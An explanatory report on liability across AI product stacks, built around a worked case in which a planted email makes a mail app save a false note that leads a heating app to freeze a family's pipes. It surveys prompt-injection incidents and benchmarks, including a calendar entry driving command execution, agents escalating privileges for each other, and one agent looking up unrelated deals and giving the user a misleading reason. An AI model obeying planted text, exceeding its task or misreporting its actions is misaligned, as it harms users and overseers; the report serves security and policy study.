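# Who is responsible when one app corrupts data that another app uses: models, platforms and downstream apps

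## The layers, the parties and a worked case of a corrupted record

Many AI products combine the work of companies that have never dealt with one another. One company trains a general language model. Another runs a service, such as a household assistant, that hosts independent apps. Other firms write those apps, which read and change the same calendars, notes and files. Engineers call this arrangement a stack because each layer rests on the one below. It lets a heating app adjust to a family's holiday without being told. It also lets one company's mistake do damage through another company's product, which raises the questions of who should have prevented the damage and who should pay for it. Several sets of rules are relevant, including voluntary security guidance, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act, and product liability law.

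### Who is in the stack

The model provider trains a general AI model and supplies it to others. The platform is the service the apps run on. It grants their permissions, holds the data they share, and often supplies the assistant that calls them. The apps come from independent makers. The user is the household or business that installs the apps and whose data they handle.

These are roles, and one company can hold several. Daniel Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that OpenAI supplies both the GPT model and the ChatGPT system built on it, while Microsoft has offered its Copilot system on OpenAI's model. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call a company "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the company receiving those inputs "downstream".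 Starting from 36 large model providers, they searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and found about 9,700 organisations with ties to one another. The map is densest around the big model companies because the search began there, and it leaves out private deals. Even so, it looks like a network with loops, and Cen and colleagues note that responsibility fragments when so many organisations jointly produce and run a system.

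Contracts cover only some of the relationships between these parties. A firm that uses a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company but, as Schnurr points out, may have none with the company that trained the model. An AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering) may also call an outside web service while it runs, and the owner of that service may not know about it.

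The makers of two apps on one platform may have no agreement with each other, even though each has accepted the platform's terms and the user has accepted each maker's terms. It would be hard for every maker to sign an agreement with all the others. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of devices and services already work with its Alexa assistant. Ten thousand makers would need almost fifty million agreements to cover every pair.

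The platform's role varies. On Alexa+, outside firms register the functions they offer through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to tools. Amazon says its AI then determines when and how to call those functions, based on what the customer seems to want. A platform of this kind hosts the apps, and its software also picks which one acts.

### The shared store

In practice, the apps are connected by a shared store, which is data that several of them can read or change. A shared store need not involve AI. Health Connect, Android's common store for health and fitness data, lets one company's app read the step counts or heart rates that another company's app recorded, if the user has granted permission. Each record includes the name of the app that wrote it, and according to Android Developers' *Read raw data*, a reading app can choose to accept records only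 from apps it names. The app's name serves as a simple provenance label, which is a note kept with a piece of data about who wrote it and how far it can be trusted.

An assistant's memory can also carry data between apps. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may remember relevant information from a connected app unless the app or the source forbids it. Other apps may then use those memories. In OpenAI's example, a design app makes a flyer using the remembered fact that the customer walks dogs for a living. A detail from a mailbox could likewise reach a product whose maker has never seen the mailbox. Disconnecting an app does not automatically delete saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, and each app provider handles the data it receives under its own terms.

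Dividing the store solves some problems. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with invented users in which Mudgal and colleagues stopped an agent from giving one person's entries to another, either by splitting the store or by checking who owned each entry. Neither measure helps inside one family's store, where every entry has the same owner. Separating the apps' data would help more, but it would defeat the purpose of sharing it.

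### How a stored record can steer an app

A language model takes in text as small pieces called tokens and predicts which token comes next. When a mail app uses a model to file an email, the app joins the developer's instructions and the email into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The model may follow that instruction.

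Engineers fixed a similar weakness in older systems. Telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a whistle at the right pitch could act as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that AT&T ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing in user text in a way that the database can never read as a command.

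David C sees no such cure for language models and thinks there may never be one. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by marking untrusted text, training models to rank genuine instructions above it, or scanning for attacks. He would rather limit what the model can do, treating it as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can persuade to use its powers on their behalf.

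Security researchers call the CV trick indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it as instructions in outside content gaining influence over an AI system that their source has no legitimate authority to direct. The attacker never accesses the system directly. The attack needs only three parties: a user with an ordinary request, an agent carrying it out, and an outside source that the agent consults.

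Memory lets an attack take effect in a later session. Suppose the model, while filing an email, obeys a sentence in it and saves a note. The session ends and the user deletes the email. The next week, another app needs some context, and the platform adds the note to that app's prompt along with everything else the household has stored. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes agents that keep an outside instruction as a rule or preference and apply it in a later session, when the original content is gone. Summarising makes the note harder to recognise. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "memory laundering" when an agent condenses outside text into its memory and later reuses the altered version.

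A model's refusal to follow a planted instruction does not necessarily stop the instruction from spreading. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that some models refused to carry out a planted instruction but left it in the memory files, where a later session or a weaker model could pick it up. Some agents even moved the risky text to a more trusted place.

A false record can also do harm without containing any instruction, because the app that reads it may behave exactly as its maker intended and still cause damage. For example, a heating app that saves energy when nobody is home may turn down the heat while someone is there if a record wrongly lists the home as empty. Testing the heating app alone would not reveal a fault.

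### The worked case

A family uses a household assistant. The platform company runs the assistant and keeps the shared store. The family has installed a mail-filing app, the writer app, which reads incoming email and saves what looks useful. It has also installed a heating app from another company, the reader app, which adjusts the boiler to the family's plans. Both makers use the same language model from the same model provider. One winter, this happens:

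1. An outsider sends the family an email containing text aimed at the model.
2. The writer app reads the email and saves a note in the shared store that the family is away. The family is at home. In the same run the app overwrites some of the family's own records.
3. The reader app reads the note and turns the heating off.
4. Pipes freeze overnight and burst. The damage comes to 18,000 euros, and the overwritten records are gone.

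Nobody traces the sender. The case involves common product features. Amazon, for example, invites customers to share emails and documents with Alexa for it to remember or act on.

Each company has a defense. The maker of the mail app did not operate the boiler. The heating company relied on a note from an app the family had chosen to install. The platform stored the note and passed it on, as it had promised to do for every app. The model provider sold a general model and may not have known anyone would connect it to a heating system. Yet if any one of the first three steps had gone differently, the pipes would not have frozen.

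Because both apps use the same model, the model provider is upstream of both the writing and the reading of the record, and a better model might have stopped the harm at either point. A provenance label like Health Connect's would have been of limited help, since it would have named the mail app, which was genuine, and left out the stranger whose email supplied the content.

The lost records are a separate harm with no repair cost. Records can also be lost without an attacker. In its advice to administrators, OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* lists data loss from model errors during write actions as a risk separate from prompt injection.

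### Duty, liability, blame and accountability

When people ask who is "responsible" for the frozen pipes, they may mean duty, liability, moral blame or accountability, which are easy to confuse. A duty is something a party must do beforehand, such as testing a mail app against hostile emails. Liability is having to pay for the harm afterwards. Moral blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and is a fitting target of resentment. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

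One party can have any of these without the others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates having to answer for something from deserving blame for it. Someone who could not reasonably have known of a gap may admit the shortfall and still be excused from blame. The heating company might be in that position. It owes the family an explanation, which may turn out to be a good excuse. Whether it also owes them money is a separate question.

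Public intuition does not settle who pays, either. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, cites an earlier study in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. It also cites research in which people who read about AI failures attributed more moral wrong to the AI, but no more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. An assistant has no money, so blaming it would not recover the family's 18,000 euros.

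### Three variants

Small changes to the facts can change which rules apply and whom they protect.

In variant (a) there is no attacker and no security breach. The family receives a genuine booking for a trip that starts on 02/08, meaning 2 August. A date-parsing bug in the writer app turns this into 8 February, and the heating goes off that day. The damage is the same, so the variant tests whether a rule written with attackers in mind is still useful when the cause is a bug.

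Harmless text can also spread this way through an AI system's memory. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several people from one shared memory. In one example, a user asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores that explanation and applies it when a later user asks the same question but means the calendar year, so the second user gets the wrong number without any warning. Across three sets of tasks, stored explanations like this changed between 57% and 71% of later results. Yang and colleagues wrote the conventions so that they would cause errors when reused, and they tested only GPT-4o, now an old model, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. They do show that it can happen even when every user acts in good faith. A filter that cleaned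 records before storage cut the rate from 57% to 6% on workplace chat tasks, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases.

In variant (b) the user is a business. The outsider's email leads the writer app to save a note that an invoice is genuine and approved, and the reader app, now a payment app, pays the 40,000 euros. The only loss is money, and the victim is a company, which may have staff to check payments and some power to negotiate terms. Laws often treat companies differently from consumers, and lost money differently from damaged property.

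The user's choices also count for more here. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users decide when the system must ask before acting, from asking every time to allowing all actions, and warns that the most permissive setting carries higher risk. It also lets eligible users set up tasks that start automatically when an email arrives. A business that had allowed all payments without confirmation would have removed the last chance for a person to check the invoice.

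In variant (c) the reader app ranks job applicants for an employer. A rival candidate sends an email that leaves a false note in the employer's store saying that another applicant has withdrawn, and the app ranks that applicant last. She uses nothing in the stack and has no contract with the platform, the app makers or the model provider. She loses a fair chance at a job, which is hard to value in money, and recruitment is an area where the EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on AI systems. She is also unlikely to find out. The employer could check the store but has no reason to, because the ranking looks normal.

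## Incidents and tests in which one app's data harmed another

Researchers have carried out most of the steps in the invented worked case on real products. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare. Only one, a theft in August 2025, had known victims. The thieves used the access that companies had given to one app to copy data from those companies' accounts on other services. The other four are demonstrations by firms that sell security software and gain from alarming findings. The vendors of the affected products have mostly accepted the facts but argued about whose job it was to act on them.

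### A calendar entry that ran code

The closest parallel to the frozen pipes is a flaw in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant for personal computers. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February 2026, describes how the flaw involves extensions that Anthropic distributes through its own marketplace. One extension lets Claude read a Google calendar, and another, Desktop Commander, lets it run commands on the computer. The researchers created a calendar entry with directions to download code from a public site and run it, then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude treated the entry as a task and passed it to Desktop Commander, which ran the code without any request for confirmation.

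Chrome runs its add-ons in a sandbox, which blocks direct access to the rest of the machine. Claude's extensions ran without a sandbox and had full rights over the computer, so a planted command could read files, use stored passwords or change system settings. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale.

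Google held the calendar, Anthropic supplied the model, the desktop program and the marketplace, and the user chose the extensions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to change the design because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson pointed to the user's role, saying the attack works only if the user has deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without permission prompts.

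Outside specialists disagreed in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said agents are meant to chain actions together, so businesses should control which extensions they deploy. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber answered that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for its coding tool, Claude Code, but had shipped the desktop extensions without one. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, thought no AI company could fix the problem properly until the industry had a common standard for permissions.

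LayerX's researcher, Roy Paz, also tried agents from Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity, and found that they asked the user before going beyond an explicit instruction. If he is right, an agent can ask for confirmation and still be useful enough to sell. Anthropic's argument that the user gave permission also covers only part of what happened. A user who lets an extension run commands has agreed that Claude may run them for the user's purposes, but it is a stretch to say the user has also agreed to let anyone who can add a calendar entry choose the commands.

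### Agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that businesses use to log and handle internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can call on one another. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that reads and summarises request tickets and another that can read, create and change records. Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. This user filed a ticket containing instructions to copy the text of a restricted ticket, with another agent's help if necessary. When an administrator set the summarising agent to work on the new ticket, it called on the record-changing agent, and the restricted text ended up in the user's own ticket.

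The trick worked because Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of the person who starts them, in this case an administrator, no matter who wrote the text they read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role.

ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" and that it follows from default settings. ServiceNow had set those defaults, which grouped agents into one team and made them visible to one another, often without the customer realising. Customers could prevent the attack's worst effects by splitting agents into narrow teams and requiring a person to approve each change to a record, but ServiceNow left each customer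 to do this separately.

In a newer test, Reco, another security vendor, planted a fake internal note in a sales lead on Salesforce's Agentforce, where an agent running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would read it. The agent had explicit instructions to treat text in such fields as passive data and to flag anything that tried to direct it. It still looked up an unrelated company's deals while preparing a follow-up message, and told the user it was checking for a conflict with existing business. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a planted record could still lead a 2026 model to take an action the user hadn't requested and give an explanation that a busy salesperson would probably accept.

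### EchoLeak and the Drift theft

Microsoft took responsibility for fixing EchoLeak, a flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single crafted email could make Copilot leak company data it had gathered to answer an employee's question, without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past both Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and its removal of suspicious links.

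Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

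Microsoft was the only app maker involved in EchoLeak. An outsider wrote the email, Microsoft ran the assistant that read it, and the customer owned the data. Microsoft could therefore fix the vulnerability for everyone at once, but the fix covered only one product. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* notes that the same kind of leak had already appeared in a dozen others.

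The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens caused harm without anyone having to fool an AI. Drift is a sales chat assistant that businesses connect to their customer records at Salesforce and to other services. Each connection uses an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one service act inside another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how a hacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The hacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

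Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Google later found that the thief had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It cancelled those tokens too and switched off the connection. Larsen and colleagues wrote that the problem did not stem from a weakness in Salesforce's core platform and that nobody had compromised Google Workspace itself. They directed questions about the impact to Salesloft or its customers.

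This may well be an accurate description of where the break-in happened, but it leaves out that each platform could cut Drift off for all its customers at once. The customers had to search their own records for exposed secrets and replace them. The Drift thief copied records and, as far as Larsen and colleagues describe, did not falsify any, so the case is a poor match for the false note in the worked case. In both cases, though, customers had let one company's app into data held by another, and a failure at the app led to a loss on the platform.

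Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers without asking customers to change anything. That is a counterexample to a security executive's complaint, in Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, that AI vendors "almost universally" answered his company's reports with "It's not our problem." Anthropic and ServiceNow left their designs alone, and both could point to a choice or setting under the customer's control. The cases suggest that vendors are less likely to change a design when they can point to such a choice, although five cases are too few to prove it. Who owned the parts explains less, since ServiceNow supplied both agents in Costello's test and still left the design alone.

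### Tests of tools that spoil each other's results

Single demonstrations give little evidence of how common a weakness is, so Li, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, tested 66 real tools, such as search engines and financial data feeds, from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. Their test program used GPT-4o to invent a malicious companion for each tool. Each companion supposedly did something useful, such as preparing the real tool's input or checking its output. The program then gave an agent ordinary tasks with the companion available, in five rounds aimed at running the companion before the real tool and five aimed at running it after.

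An attack counted if it worked in at least one of the five rounds in either position. By that measure the companion inserted itself into the work of 50 of the 66 tools, collected data from 48, and corrupted the input or results of 45. In one run, the companion changed the agent's request for Netflix's share price to a request for Nike's.

Counting an attack as successful if it works once in five tries favors the attacker, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The companions were also designed to be malicious, whereas the mail app in the worked case is not. But the agent passed one tool's output to the next without checking whether it was true, much as the heating app acts on the note about the empty house.

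Models that resist planted commands may still accept planted facts. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on documents containing hidden text. Average attack success ranged from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions succeeded 30% of the time, while attempts to falsify content always succeeded. On Claude Sonnet 5, overrides never worked and three other kinds of attack succeeded 5% of the time or less, so its 10.7% average must come largely from the remaining kinds, which include falsification.

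Training the model to ignore commands could have helped prevent the family's loss when the mail app read the email, but not when the heating app read the note, because the note contains no command.

### How often planted instructions succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public contest on indirect prompt injection. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models of late 2025 in 41 scenarios, including home automation, finance and coding. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it in its reply to the user.

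The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite Opus 4.5's low rate, participants successfully attacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 attacks in their collection that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models.

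Participants could see the conversation and the target action before writing an attack, and try again after seeing the response. A stranger emailing a family would usually have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for one-turn attacks. But the stranger could install the same assistant and practise on it.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, that chance was 57.1%. If attempts were independent, 200 attempts with a 17.8% success rate would almost certainly include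 a success. The lower actual figure suggests that attacks on some tasks failed however often they were repeated.

Models have improved since. According to The Decoder, attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. On a general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says its later model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

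Attackers have improved as well. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether near-perfect scores meant the problem was solved (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). They invented 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted the agent to use a tool unrelated to the user's request. For instance, the user might be booking a tutor while the planted text contained an instruction to add an entry to a health log. Sixteen AI agents, working in pairs and sharing notes, searched for wording that worked, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

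Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in one each. With a limit of 150 attempts, Argon withstood every attack by the weaker Gemini models but only 87% of those it devised itself. A model's score on such a test can therefore go out of date when a better attacker appears.

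These figures are for models without the filters that Google adds in its products, and many of the planted actions were harmless. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outer defences switched on, the swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with only 25 attempts at each. The tasks, attacker and number of attempts all differed, so comparing the two results does not show how much the filters help.

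An attack can also make an assistant less useful even when the assistant resists it. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, an AI judge found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of them, but the share of tasks it completed usefully fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. GPT-5-Nano had the same compromise rate, and its share fell only from 65.0% to 63.3%. A household assistant that resists the planted text is safer than one that obeys it, but it is still less useful if it then fails to file the mail.

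### The connectors people install

The conditions for such attacks are common among connectors, the small servers that link assistants to outside services through the Model Context Protocol. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a count by Stein of 177,436 published tools, in which the share of use going to tools that modify outside systems grew from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A wrong record may mislead a person if a tool only displays it, but it can make a tool that acts on it send a payment or turn off a boiler.

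Connector servers often lack basic security. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a scan of connector servers reachable over the internet, which found no OAuth login layer on 91.8% of those audited while running. Some of these servers may check callers in another way or offer only public information, so the figure is not the share that an attacker could break into. More worryingly, the scan found 687 tools that let a caller run system commands with no access control. Over about three days, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared, which would leave a harmed user with little chance of finding the maker.

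Another study, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), collected 53 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 45 connector servers. The true total could be higher, since some vulnerabilities may not have been found or reported.

The servers have many makers, but three marketplaces, Smithery, MCPMarket and Pulse MCP, supplied over two-thirds of the 6,137 server projects in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026). The count reflects where researchers found servers, and users may install them from elsewhere. Still, checks at a few marketplaces could cover much of the supply. Li and colleagues doubt that checks alone would be enough, because a tool can load its description from the maker's server after approval, and phone app stores have also let malicious apps through.

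### What labels and separation achieved

Li and colleagues also ran their attacks against four existing defences, using ten of the vulnerable tools. Spotlighting puts markers around a tool's output so that the model will not take it as instructions. A trained detector looks for injected text. A tool filter removes tools the task does not seem to need, and a data minimiser trims what the agent passes to each tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the companion corrupted data, by its position.

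| Defence | Companion runs before the real tool | Companion runs after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 40.7% |
| Spotlighting | 18.6% | 35.3% |
| Injection detector | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Tool filter | 12.9% | 43.5% |
| Data minimiser | 11.1% | 46.7% |

The tests covered ten tools with five attempts at each, so every figure rests on a few dozen runs at most, and differences of ten points may be chance. No defence came close to stopping the corruption. Li and colleagues explain that the corrupted output contained no instructions, so the markers and the detector had nothing to detect. The tool filter kept companions out most effectively, but it sometimes removed the legitimate tool as well. For a question about share prices, it discarded both the companion and the search engine the agent needed.

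Cleaning records before they entered a shared memory did better in Yang and colleagues' tests of harmless users, but by a much wider margin on workplace chat than on one hospital database. Results depend heavily on whether the filter can recognise what makes a record misleading.

IsolateGPT, a design by Li and colleagues, separates tools by running each in its own environment and asking the user before a tool reaches the chat history or memory. It can stop a tool from taking data unrelated to its job. It is weaker against a tool that requests data it plausibly needs, because an ordinary user cannot tell that the request is dishonest. For example, a family that installed a heating app to follow their holiday plans would naturally let it read those plans.

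More ambitious designs rebuild the agent so that untrusted text cannot determine which actions it takes. Kurakin and colleagues name two, CaMeL and FIDES, but their experiments cover only the models. A design of this kind could have prevented the calendar entry from determining which command ran on the user's computer. It would not have been enough to protect the pipes, because the heating app is supposed to adjust the boiler based on information about holidays. To catch the error, the system would also have to keep a record that the note came from a stranger's email, and the heating app would have to treat the note as less reliable for that reason.

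### The limits of prevention

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubted that prompt injection will ever be completely cured, and the AI companies largely agree. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. An Anthropic spokesperson told CSO Online that all language models are susceptible. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that the problem is "quite far from solved" and that defence should not rely on hardening the model alone. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, also call for defences in the system around the model.

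Claude Opus 5's perfect score in the browser tests is the best evidence on the other side, but it covers only 129 scenarios and the attacks that Anthropic tried on them. Gemini 4 Argon also looked perfect until it faced a stronger attacker.

No company can therefore currently meet a duty to supply a model that no text can mislead. Companies can meet a duty to limit what a misled model can do. In the cases here, the assistant can ask for confirmation before a calendar entry leads to a command, an agent reading a stranger's ticket can work without administrator rights, and a platform can cut off an app whose keys have leaked. In the worked case, the heating app could have checked a motion sensor or messaged the family before letting the house freeze. Either precaution would also have worked in variant (a), where the false record came from a misread date and not from an attack that a model could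 have resisted.

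## Grounds for giving someone a duty: control, knowledge, cost and benefit

Any one of four companies could have made the frozen pipes less likely. It would be wasteful to make all four take every possible precaution, but if none of them has to act, the family is left with a bill of 18,000 euros. A lawmaker therefore needs a reason to choose one company over another. The main possible reasons are that the company controlled the part that failed, knew about the risk, could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, benefits from the activity, or is able to pay or insure.

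### The problem of many hands

Political theorists faced this difficulty before software makers did. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, asked how anyone could hold a single official morally responsible for a government decision to which many officials contributed. He called this the problem of many hands, and returned to it in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). The usual answers were to blame whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the group as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and did so willingly. Officials can still have excuses under these tests, such as having made no difference or not having known.

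A stack of AI products is a harder case than a ministry, because no company is in charge of all the others. Blaming the group does not help the family either, since the group has no money of its own to compensate them. Thompson's tests apply to each company, but under those tests all four companies in the worked case have an excuse.

Thompson was writing about blame, and the grounds for giving someone a duty can differ from the grounds for blaming them. For example, a company may deserve no blame for the first frozen house and still be the right one to prevent the second.

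### Control over the part that failed

A company controls a part of the stack if it can change how that part behaves or switch it off. If duties are based on control, the duty goes to the company that controls the part that failed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes basing liability on control alone. A register would record who holds each layer of an AI system, and the company that controls a layer would be liable for failures in that layer.

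The register would show who holds each layer, but someone would still have to decide which layer failed. In the worked case, the mail app saved a false note, the model followed a stranger's text, the platform passed the note on without a warning, and the heating app relied on it. Any of these could count as the failure, or possibly none of them, because each part may have worked as its maker intended.

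*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, gives an example of harm that occurs even though no component is broken. An employee tells a company's support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response, turning a passing complaint into a formal report. Testing each component separately could miss this problem, and each company can usually see and control only its own component.

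Control is a better ground for assigning a duty in variant (a), where a bug made the mail app misread the date of the family's trip. Only the app's maker can fix that code. The platform controls the connections between apps, deciding which records an app may read and what information travels with them. If the failure is that a doubtful note passed from one app to another, control is a reason to give the platform the duty.

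### Knowledge of the risk

Knowledge can be general or specific. The model provider knows that planted text can mislead its model, but it may not know that anyone has connected the model to a heating system. The heating company knows that pipes can freeze in an unheated house, but it may never have heard of the mail app. The mail app's maker knows that its product reads messages from strangers. The platform can see that one app writes to the store and another acts on the data there.

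In older AI products, which did one job, the same people often knew both the product's weaknesses and its uses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the developer and deployer of such a system can know or at least foresee its possible harms. General-purpose AI divides the work, and therefore the knowledge, among more companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who know their models' weaknesses and users who know the models' uses, with neither group knowing both. Putting every duty on one company would make it responsible for things it could neither know nor control.

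Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would also give its suppliers duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which supplies such systems, helped pay for the research, which is a reason to look closely at the decision to keep primary responsibility with the customer.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that everyone who shapes an AI system owes a duty of care, and that how much responsibility each person has depends on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Deciding that a stored note may switch off a boiler is a much more specific choice than deciding how to train a general model, so on this approach the heating company would seem to have more responsibility than the model provider. The approach can rank the companies,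 but Hilbert lists as an open problem how to determine each one's share when many have built a system together.

If a company has a duty only when it knows about a risk, it has a reason not to find out. The duty therefore has to cover risks the company could reasonably learn about. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to take on the tasks for which they have enough information or ability, could develop enough ability, or have substantially more of either than others in the value chain. Under that advice, a platform could not excuse itself by choosing not to examine how its apps use one another's records.

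### The lowest cost of prevention

The cheapest cost avoider, an idea from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Under the usual test for carelessness, named after the judge Learned Hand, a party is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A court applying the Hand test has to work out both amounts. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, instead proposed asking which party was best placed to compare these costs and act on the answer. That party would pay for the accident whether or not it had been careless.

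In the worked case, one measure by the platform could protect every pair of apps that share a record, while each app maker would have to protect its own product separately. That suggests the platform is the cheapest cost avoider. But it might cost very little for the heating app to message the family before it turns off the heat. The cost of a measure also includes the nuisance to users, and a household that has to confirm every change will soon doubt that the assistant was worth buying.

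*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) offers some support for putting the duty on the heating company. In its simulation of data markets, total welfare was highest when liability moved to the downstream buyer. But a data buyer chooses a seller and can pay less for risky data, while the heating app takes whatever the shared store contains. The result therefore applies here only if the heating company can judge a note and refuse it.

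### Benefit from the activity

On the ground of benefit, whoever gains from an activity should bear its losses. One reason is fairness. Another is that a business that keeps the profits but leaves others to bear the losses from accidents will expand a risky activity too far. Legal writers sometimes call this idea enterprise liability. On this view, accidents are a predictable result of doing business, and the business should pay for them as it pays for electricity.

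Stein (2017), in *The Domain of Torts*, claims that benefit already shapes American liability law. He argues that the rules for activities carried on for purely private benefit differ from the rules for activities that benefit the public. His theory describes how courts behave but does not by itself show that they are right.

Benefit is a poor guide to choosing among the four companies, because they all gain. The platform becomes more useful when apps share data, the app makers find customers, and the model provider sells more use of its model. The family also gains, through lower heating bills, so by the same reasoning it could have to bear part of its own loss. Benefit is a clearer guide in variant (c), where a job applicant loses her place in the ranking because of a false note. She gained nothing from the employer's software or the rest of the stack, so benefit gives no reason to leave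 the loss with her.

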